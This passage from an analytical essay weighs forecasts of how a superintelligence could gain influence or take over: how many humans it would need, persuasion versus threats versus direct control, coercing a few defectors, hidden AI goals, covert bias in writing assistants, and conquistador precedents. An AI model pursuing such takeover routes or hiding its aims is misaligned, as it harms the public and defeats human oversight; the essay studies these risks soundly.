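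Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI systems to do this work before then, because automating it would be profitable. AIs may also learn well enough to study the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee isn't sure that automation would make chip factories much more profitable, since machines already do most of the routine work. But he agrees that being able to build more factories would be worth a lot, which gives companies a reason to try.

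They also disagree about robots. Cotra says companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, though she accepts the robots aren't very useful yet. She suspects they mainly lack good enough brains, which AI research is improving quickly. Lee thinks their bodies are a serious problem too. Human hands are full of touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it. People can also work for decades, while a prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days.

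### How fast robots could spread

Suppose that companies make 10,000 useful humanoid robots this year and double their output every year. The total number they will have built after *n* years is

10,000 × (2ⁿ − 1).

That comes to about 10 million after ten years. It would take 14 years to pass 100 million and 17 to pass a billion. Cotra thinks millions of bodies could sustain an AI population of reasonable size, so steady doubling would be fast enough for her forecast. Lee speaks of 100 million or a billion robots, and doubling would fit his estimate that production on that scale would take 10 to 20 years from the first good prototype. Much of the gap between their forecasts therefore comes from how many robots AI would need, and from Lee's view that the doubling hasn't really begun.

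This calculation depends heavily on how long the robots last. If each robot worked for only a week and nobody could repair it, about 100,000 would be working at any time in the tenth year, instead of 10 million. Cost matters too. Forethought cites a 2025 estimate that a humanoid robot cost about $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production, but a low hourly cost would not help much if the robot couldn't do the job.

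Lee bases his caution on machines that already worked well but spread slowly. Six years before the interview, he visited a university where small wheeled robots were delivering lunches, and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company that makes them has grown a lot since then, but most places still don't have them. Lee expects driverless cars to spread slowly too. He says Waymo's driverless taxi technology basically works now, but that it will take years before most taxis are driverless, because building factories and getting regulators' approval take time.

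Lee says that for most factory tasks, a simple robot bolted to the floor is cheaper and more durable than a humanoid and can do 90% of the work, while a person carries the parts to it. Even if robots did 99% of every job, people would still have to do the rest in a mine in Chile, up a telephone pole or in a crawl space, and one person couldn't do the last 1% of a hundred jobs in a hundred different places.

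The evidence on security forces concerns surveillance more than robot soldiers. Carvalho cites research by Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman (2023), who found that local governments in China respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these purchases help suppress further unrest. China also exports the technology, particularly to autocracies and weak democracies. A government with facial recognition may need fewer police officers to identify protesters, but it still needs people to arrest them.

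Cotra and Lee would look for somewhat different signs over the next two or three years. Cotra wants to track improvements in robot hands, the number of humanoids that companies make, and how well robots cope with small changes in their surroundings. She would also like someone to count the people needed at every stage of AI production, from power plants to chip factories. Lee would watch how many humanoids there are, what they can do, how much they cost and how easy they are to repair. If other robots improved quickly but companies made few humanoids, he would take it as a sign that people were still essential. Cotra is less concerned about what the robots look like, as long as machines take over more of the work.

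### How many people an AI would still need

The number of people AI needs could fall a long way before it reached zero. Lee can imagine a society in which an AI makes all the important decisions, and people wear cameras and earpieces and do exactly what it tells them. He thinks this could become technically possible a decade or more before robots could replace those people, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. Cotra suggested such an AI might need only thousands of people, while Lee thought it would probably need tens of millions.

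Cotra guesses that today's AI systems also depend on tens of millions of people. She thinks needing a thousand people rather than a million would make a big difference to an AI trying to take over. If it needed only thousands or hundreds, coercing a few people or finding a few willing defectors might be enough. This is the same narrowing as in the example of the ten operators, but across the whole economy.

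Clark treats progress towards self-sustaining AI as a measure of how much bargaining power people are losing. That power depends on how hard people are to replace as well as how many there are. A few thousand chip technicians whose knowledge nobody has written down would have more of it than millions of workers whom an AI could easily replace. They would also be hard to coerce, because a guard couldn't tell whether a technician had chosen a wrong setting on purpose.

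### Persuasion early and direct control later

These arguments suggest that different channels could matter at different times. While an AI or its owner needed millions of people, it would have to keep most of them cooperative, as Hume argued. As machines took over more work, it would mainly need to persuade officials, operators and technicians. An AI that no longer needed anyone could rely on direct control, as the objectors claim.

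The proposal assumes that AI becomes good at persuasion before it can control much directly. The experiments against champion debaters fit that order. But AI systems have also become good at hacking, and companies already let them change code that affects millions of people. If people voluntarily hand over more decisions, an AI could gain direct control of important systems while it still depended on human workers.

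It also matters whether machines replace soldiers or workers first. An army might automate its forces long before anyone could automate every mine and power line. A ruler would then still need millions of workers but few soldiers, and could force the workers to obey. Threats would become the main channel for a time, after persuasion and before direct control. Cotra accepts that an AI might take and keep control of the world while still relying on people for important physical tasks. The workers with earpieces could refuse to cooperate in a society with human police, but refusing would be much harder if robots were guarding them.

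How long persuasion would matter depends on how soon AI could stop needing people. Cotra thinks this could happen within about ten years, while Lee's median forecast implies that AI would need at least some people for half a century. It could happen even faster if, as Cotra thinks possible, a superintelligence designed microscopic machines that copy themselves from common materials, and so did without most of today's factories. The number of people it needed could then fall so suddenly that there would be almost no period in which it had to persuade only a few.

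Real-world testing could slow this down. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss Narayanan's argument that systems such as driverless cars have to operate and fail in real conditions before they can improve. Collecting that experience takes time, and people may not want the system tested on them. A superintelligence might learn more from each failure, but it would still have to test its mining robots in an actual mine.

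Governments could also choose to keep people in important positions. Forethought tentatively suggests a rule that would forbid fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens and leave human soldiers to deal with any human uprising. The soldiers could still refuse, so anyone who wanted to use the army at home would have to persuade them. The country would have to pay their wages and accept slower responses, and it could keep the rule only while it could defend itself against rivals with fully automated armies.

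## Which data and precedents can support a forecast

Nobody has observed a superintelligence running a ministry, an army or a chip factory, so every forecast in this dispute extrapolates from something else. The objectors use states, companies and conquerors as their reference class, and they need to justify that choice as much as others need to justify using chatbots.

### One case, many classes

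Suppose an insurer wants to estimate the chance that Maria, a 50-year-old who smokes and runs marathons, will die within ten years. In the insurer's records, 12% of smokers her age died within ten years, compared with 2% of marathon runners. Both figures are accurate, so the insurer can't tell from the records alone which one to use for Maria. It could look for marathon runners who smoke, but it may have only four of them on file. If it keeps narrowing the group by adding facts about Maria, she will eventually be the only person left in it.

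This is the reference class problem. Philosophers usually treated it as a problem for defining probability as the frequency of an outcome within a class. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that it also affects definitions based on logic, physical tendencies or degrees of belief, at least in the versions informative enough to guide decisions. He proposed that probability is always relative to a condition. Maria has one chance of dying given that she smokes and another given that she runs, but no chance of dying apart from any condition. There is then no need to ask which number is the true one, but Hájek conceded that people still have to work out which number to act on.

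A superintelligence is a computer program that can talk, like a chatbot. It may control money and staff, like a company, and it may have better technology than anyone else, like a conquistador. Each comparison leads to a different forecast, and there are no earlier superintelligences, which would be the best precedent. Anyone who objects that chatbots differ from a superintelligence has to name a difference that affects the outcome, because every available precedent differs in some way. It matters that chatbots in experiments have nothing to spend, but it probably doesn't matter that they run on older chips.

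Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, distinguish predicting a single case from making many predictions at once. An insurer with 100,000 customers can check its predictions against what happened to smokers, to runners and to people who are both, and correct the wrong ones. Roth and Tolbert argue that purely statistical tools can greatly reduce the reference class problem at that scale, though these tools can't solve it for one individual.

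Researchers have recorded tens of thousands of persuasive conversations, so they are well placed to forecast how much next year's chatbots will change people's views in a 15-minute chat. But superintelligence may arrive only once, so anyone forecasting its effects has to choose a reference class based on what causes influence, which people disagree about.

### Size, mechanism and direction

An opinion experiment might help predict how much a superintelligence would change society, by what means, or in whose favour. These are separate questions. If a city with an AI planner ends up with more motorways and fewer parks, we can ask how much of the city changed, whether the AI persuaded the voters or simply drew up the plans, and why drivers did better than pedestrians.

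The objection does the most damage to forecasts of size. Suppose we could add up all of a superintelligence's influence on one scale, and that experiments had shown that conversation would contribute 10 units. Then

total influence = 10 ÷ conversation's share of the total.

Suppose experiments put the effect of an AI's conversations on society at 10 units. If conversation accounts for 90% of the AI's total effect, the total is about 11 units. If it accounts for 1%, the total is 1,000. The experiments don't measure that share, so a forecast of the total could be wrong by a factor of 90 even if the figure of 10 is exact. The total could also be below 10, because an AI that could buy what it wanted might not argue for it.

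Persuasion studies also offer little help in forecasting how a superintelligence would influence people, because researchers choose the means of influence when they design the study. They give the chatbot only words, so it can influence people only through conversation. The finding that facts persuade better than appeals to a listener's values may still hold when a superintelligence argues with someone, but it doesn't show how often an AI with a large budget would choose to argue.

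The direction of an AI's influence, however, may not depend on the channel. Suppose an AI gives more weight to cheap electricity than to wild rivers. It might argue for a dam, lend money to the builder or, if it has the authority, approve the permit itself. Each action makes the dam more likely. If we knew what future systems would favour, we could partly forecast their effect on society without knowing which channel they would use.

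The relevant evidence comes from studies of what models favour when nobody has assigned them a side. Most persuasion experiments can't show this, because the researchers tell the chatbot which side to take.

### Whether later systems would inherit present leanings

Current models have political leanings. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gave 43 models the same questions that American legislators, Supreme Court justices and voters had faced. On the voters' survey, every model it placed fell on the Democratic side. *PoliticsBench* (2026) had eight models act out political scenarios. Seven leaned left, scoring between 19 and 39 on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to 100 (most liberal). The eighth, Grok, averaged about −8, which was too close to zero to count as a clear lean.

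Later systems could inherit such leanings because they learn from much of the same text, including text that earlier models wrote, and because a company may reuse its training methods. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) traced successive models in the GPT, Qwen and Llama families and found that the values they expressed clustered more tightly with each generation.

The main reason for doubt is that much of the political leaning seems to come from post-training, which a company can change with every release. Aldahoul and colleagues compared three models before and after this stage. Before post-training, the models were mostly near the political centre, though one already leaned left on one of the two surveys. Afterwards, all three scored close to strong Democrats. *Do LLMs Have Values?* also found that post-training shifted different models' values in different directions.

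Leanings can also change quickly. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) ran the same scripted political conversations with Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. Grok 3 took a position in no more than 8% of its early answers. Grok 4.3 took positions more readily, and adapted its answers to conservative users but not to liberal ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes tests of ChatGPT-5 that Kirgis and colleagues ran two months apart under the same model name. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed in that time.

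A single score can also hide differences between issues. In the survey by Aldahoul and colleagues, Mistral Large gave liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative ones on policing. The models answered as imaginary voters, and most appeared more moderate when they answered as judges. We can't assume that a model would run a city's budget according to the views it expresses as a voter. A misaligned AI might give whatever answers its trainers rewarded while pursuing something else, and an obedient one might follow its owner's preferences.

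Researchers could test part of this now by asking several companies' successive models about transport policy, then having each model run the same simulated city for ten simulated years. If the models that recommended buses also funded them, and new versions resembled old ones, we would have better grounds for forecasting the direction in which a superintelligence would push society.

### Influence without an instruction to persuade

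An AI's leaning matters more if it affects people who never asked for its opinion. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test with GPT-3, which predates ChatGPT. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had secretly set the assistant to favour one side.

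In a survey afterwards, 45% of people whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written without an assistant. An assistant that criticised social media had a similar effect in the other direction. Even among participants who disagreed with the assistant, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced.

Jakesch and colleagues suspected that the suggestions changed what people thought about while they were forming an opinion. Convenience doesn't fully explain the result, since participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion. The effect also appeared from the first sentence and stayed steady, whereas the researchers would have expected persuasion through argument to build up gradually.

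A larger follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, reports two experiments with 2,582 participants on topics including the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw biased suggestions moved almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a scale from 1 to 5. That is roughly 12 points on a 0 to 100 scale, about the same shift a chatbot produces by arguing openly. People who accepted none of the suggestions also shifted, and warning participants that the AI could make mistakes did little to reduce the effect.

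The researchers chose the bias in both studies, so the results show that an assistant can move people without their noticing, but not that ordinary assistants do. Evidence is mixed on models that haven't been told to take a side. For *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) recruited 935 registered American voters while Joe Biden was still running for re-election, and had most of them discuss his and Donald Trump's policies with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4. The researchers didn't ask the models to persuade anyone, but the models consistently favoured Biden, and his lead in the sample grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points after five exchanges.

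Aldahoul and colleagues found no such effect. In their experiment, voters moved towards the model's position by 3.5 points on average, but only because some models had instructions to argue for a side. The other models had no detectable effect, and the researchers could rule out the smallest effect they had decided in advance to count as meaningful. The two studies used different models and subjects, and it may be easier to change someone's choice between two candidates than their view of a policy. Potter and colleagues also couldn't say which feature of the conversations had moved people.

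Influence can also change people's priorities without changing their positions. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 Americans to advise people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything or advocate any values. The others read a fixed list of considerations that the same models had produced. People who talked with any of the three models put more weight than the readers did on personal goals, such as achievement, relative to duties and concern for others. The difference was between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations, a small to medium effect.

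Rival assistants with opposite political leanings may partly cancel out each other's influence, but assistants that all pushed people the same way would not. However, the shift had almost disappeared by the next task. The advice people wrote hadn't become more alike either, so a common push doesn't necessarily lead everyone to the same decision.

### Feedback between models and culture

Small influences could last longer if new AI models learned from people whom older models had already influenced. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies this loop with a mathematical model. Suppose 100 people each estimate the same quantity, such as the long-term effect of a tax. They give their estimates to an AI, which combines them and reports the result to everyone. Each person treats the report as independent evidence, although it already includes their own view. They become more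 confident and tell the AI so, and the AI counts the same evidence again.

The outcome depends on whether

number of people × weight the AI gives each person × weight each person gives the AI

is greater than 1. With 100 people and weights of 0.1, the product is exactly 1, so slightly more trust on either side is enough to make the group settle confidently on a wrong answer. If people halve the weight they give the AI, the product falls to 0.5 and the group eventually finds the truth.

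Even a billion users may not push the product above 1, because the weights tend to shrink as a group grows. A person may learn less from a poll of five million strangers than from talking with five friends. Qiu and colleagues also point out that people check facts and that models can learn from sources other than their users.

The researchers then simulated the loop with GPT-4.1 Nano, a small language model, which played 100 people and an authority they consulted. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the range. One run began with two opposed camps, and after 200 rounds almost everybody was on the same side. Real people would probably disagree for longer than 100 copies of one model.

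Experimental evidence supports the step in which people defer to the AI. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad, and then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their own answer about a third of the time when the AI's answer differed from theirs, and almost never when it matched.

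Qiu and colleagues studied ordinary use of ChatGPT through about 838,000 conversations on a site that gave people access to it. They measured how varied the moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages were. The trend in variety turned downward at each of the three model updates they could study. But over the whole year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. Among the heaviest users, the estimated effect of updates on variety was negative on all six measures, but statistically significant on only two. The researchers call this early evidence and don't know why the drops occurred. People may have started using the chatbot for a narrower range of tasks without changing what they believed.

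If the loop is real, present leanings could outlast the models that have them, but they aren't guaranteed to. In the mathematical model, the wrong answer a group settles on depends on early chance errors. So we might be able to forecast that some set of views would become entrenched, but not which.

### Conquest as a precedent

The precedents that objectors cite also need testing. In an essay on three early sixteenth-century campaigns, Kokotajlo argued that a small force can sometimes conquer a much larger society with only moderately better technology and strategy. He thought this made a takeover by a small AI less implausible than people often suppose.

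Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, fell within about two years. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, captured the emperor in an ambush and gave orders through him. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and he seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, sometimes from enemies with more cannons than he had.

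These cases support the objector in one respect. A survey of how people in Tenochtitlán responded to Spanish arguments would have been a poor guide to what was about to happen to them. But the conquerors also depended heavily on talking. Cortés made his final assault on the city with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, many of whom resented Aztec rule. Pizarro got close to the emperor by promising that he came in peace, and Afonso exploited local conflicts to gain allies.

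Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have conquered Mexico. He suspects that the Spaniards' other advantage was diplomatic and strategic skill gained from earlier conquests. They knew whom they could win over and which promises they could get away with breaking. As a modern equivalent, he suggests a war in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers gradually become the real rulers.

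Disease complicates the comparison. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, part of a history textbook, says smallpox contributed as much to the fall of Tenochtitlán as military resources and strategy. Kokotajlo replied that the disease struck Cortés's allies too, and that it played no part in Afonso's success. He cautioned in the essay that he was not a historian, but said in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that reading history books hadn't changed his overall opinion. If smallpox mattered as much as the textbook says, the Mexican case mainly shows what a small force can do to a society already in crisis.

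We also can't estimate from three victories how often such attempts succeed. Kokotajlo argues that he didn't pick rare successes, since the two largest empires in the Americas both fell. But Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest Cortés, later led an expedition to Florida in which only four of the roughly 300 men who marched inland survived. The successes also weren't independent, because Pizarro could copy Cortés.

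Conquest is a more encouraging precedent for forecasting the direction of social change. Someone who knew Spain well in 1500 could have guessed that Spanish rule would spread Catholicism and the Spanish language, even without knowing whether that rule would come through trade, marriage or war. Present models' leanings might support a similar forecast, provided the system that gains power still has them.

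### Companies and religions

Grace used large companies as an example of powerful agents that people mostly keep under control. At a 2025 workshop described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, the legal scholar Kirthana Singh Khurana argued that companies and AI systems both need constraints to make them act in the public interest. Audience members suggested studying how societies have corrected companies that misbehaved.

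Companies are also numerous and leave good records, so they suit the statistical approach. A researcher could count how often large companies get a law changed or take over work that a government used to do. Very few have ruled a country. The main exception is the East India Company, which defeated the ruler of Bengal in 1757 after its officer Robert Clive persuaded the ruler's army commander to change sides. The company later gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes. Force, money and persuasion all contributed, so it is hard to use the case as evidence for any one channel.

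The record of modern companies is a reasonable guide to an AI that also depends on human workers and has to obey the courts, but a poor guide to one that has replaced its workers with robots.

People who think persuasion matters most might prefer religions as a precedent. *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, an essay on cultural evolution, points to the large crosses on Alpine summits, which are hard to explain by human biology. People carried them up there because of ideas that had spread from person to person for centuries.

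The growth of a religion also shows why measured effects can mislead even when persuasion is the right channel. A faith with 1,000 followers that grew by 3.4% a year would have about 32 million after 310 years. At that rate, every 30 believers would add about one person a year, and a 15-minute experiment with a preacher would probably detect no effect. But religions have also grown through large families, conquest and the support of rulers, so their success is no clearer evidence for persuasion than Cortés's success is for force.

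| Precedent | Similarity to a superintelligence | Main difference | Cases available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots in experiments | Related technology, and perhaps similar leanings | No money or authority | Tens of thousands of conversations |
| Conquerors | Few in number, with better technology | Human, with human followers | A handful, some copied from others |
| Companies | Property, staff and aims of their own | Depend on people who can refuse | Many thousands |
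| Religions | Change behaviour over generations | Spread slowly, from person to person | A few very large ones |

None of these precedents is the best match in every respect. The workshop was organised by Duvenaud, a computer scientist. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, he considers historical parallels useful for foresight but wished he had asked the speakers for more precise hypotheses. Without a stated prediction, almost any later event can seem to fit a precedent.

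### Which inferences survive

Opinion experiments support forecasts about the next few generations of chatbots, including how far they will change the opinions of people who talk with them. They can also support a forecast that if a superintelligence tries to change people's opinions by talking, some of what works today may still work. They can't support an estimate of its total influence or show that conversation would be its main channel.

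Studies of models' leanings give some evidence about the direction in which a future system might influence society. A new model will probably resemble the one its company released a few months earlier, though there have been exceptions. Resemblance is much less likely over many generations, so researchers would need to repeat the measurements with each release.

The objectors' precedents show that a small group can take control of a large society without first winning over most of its people. Opinion scores therefore don't set an upper limit on an AI's power. But the precedents don't show how likely a takeover is, and they give little support to the stronger claim that persuasion would hardly matter. To support that claim, objectors would need cases in which a small force won without local allies, and Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso all had local allies.
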